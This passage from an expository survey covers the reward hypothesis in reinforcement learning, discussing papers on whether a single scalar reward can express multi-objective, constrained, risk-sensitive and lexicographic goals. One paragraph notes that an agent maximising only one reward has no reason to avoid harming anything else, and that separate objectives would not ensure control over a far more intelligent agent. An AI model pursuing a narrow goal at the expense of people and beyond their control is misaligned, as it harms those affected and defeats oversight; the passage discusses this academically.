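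In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the related but distinct claim that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and its abilities. For example, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion. They wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Such solutions, they argued, usually don't generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

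In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that the vector is the general case, because a single reward is a vector with one component. They also argued that a weighted sum misses some trade-offs and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. They are right about weighted sums and the full lexicographic order, but their arguments don't rule out other kinds of single reward, such as the one that sends the animal to place 4.

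Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and salt, and the relative weight the brain gives each one changes with hunger and thirst. This is weaker evidence, because a single reward can also depend on the state and give food more weight when the animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution has a single objective, reproduction, and that a single reward could account for learning, imitation and basic language.

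They make three practical arguments, which don't depend on what a single number can express. An agent that stores vectors can adapt quickly when its users' priorities change, as Natarajan and Tadepalli's agent did. It can also report which objectives it sacrificed for which others, so people can review and correct its decisions. And an agent that pursues only pebbles has no reason to avoid harming anything else. They admit that separate objectives wouldn't guarantee control over an agent far more intelligent than people.

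#### Conditions for the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues work out when the reward hypothesis holds. They add a fifth axiom, about time, to the other four. Under this axiom, putting the same event before each of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which may depend on the event. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected sum of some reward that depends only on the latest step and is discounted by such factors. Without the fifth axiom, the reward may need to depend on earlier steps too.

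They conclude that limits on averages don't always fit their notion of a goal, because such limits violate the axioms of independence and continuity. This can be seen as a flaw in either the limits or the axioms. A company with a monthly energy budget has a good reason to let Tuesday's choices depend on what happens on other days. A defender of independence could reply that the outcome is the whole month rather than a single day, and that a utility for whole months can include the budget. This reply works for a limit on the energy the company actually uses in a month, but not for a limit on its expected use.

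In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that the difficulty of expressing a task as a reward depends on what "express" means. If the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, the problem is trivial, because the designer can assign a reward of 0 to that policy's actions and −1 to all others. Skalse and Abate instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex task. In the maze with hay first, a reward of 1 for place 1 and 0 elsewhere has the right optimum, but it treats the other three places as equal, so it gives no guidance to an algorithm that misses place 1.

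Under this stricter standard, they consider rankings that depend only on the average discounted value of each objective. They prove that a single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the objectives gives the same ranking. This is because every value is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two policies with the same hay and carrot always have the same value under the new reward, that value must be a linear combination of hay and carrot. A single reward therefore cannot reproduce lexicographic orders, limits, or rules that maximise the worst objective, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to one that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the utilities of several people into one for the group.

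They have a similar result for risk. Someone may prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A designer might try to represent this preference by choosing new rewards whose total is a curved function of the old total. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new reward depends only on the state and action, no such reward ranks all possible sequences of steps correctly. Silver and colleagues' claim about attitudes to risk is therefore true in general only if the state includes enough of the past. This doesn't contradict Bowling and colleagues, whose first construction uses rewards that depend on the whole history.

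Some goals, such as "always be able to return to the start", concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. For a known maze, a designer can list the places with no way back and penalize them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses this goal in every environment, so the designer would need a new list for each maze.

#### Sets of policies and changing rewards

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that some tasks have no suitable reward, even when the reward only has to make the right set of policies optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example "always go in the same direction". If a reward makes always going left and always going right both optimal, then both directions are optimal in every state, so switching between them is optimal too. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that decide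 whether a given task has a suitable reward and construct one if it does.

A reward that changes during learning can express some goals that a fixed reward can't. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are convex functions of how often an agent visits each state and takes each action, a class that includes constrained problems. It shows that, in general, a fixed reward can't express these goals, but that they can be recast as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. The moving multiplier in the maze works this way.

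Later work has mostly treated the hypothesis as conditional. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that its truth depends on what one means by goals and purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single reward excludes goals that people can't compare or can't measure on a common scale, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. When people can't compare goals, their preferences violate the completeness axiom. For example, the guinea pig's owner may have no view on whether place 3 is better than place 4, but any single reward either ranks them or treats them as exactly equal.
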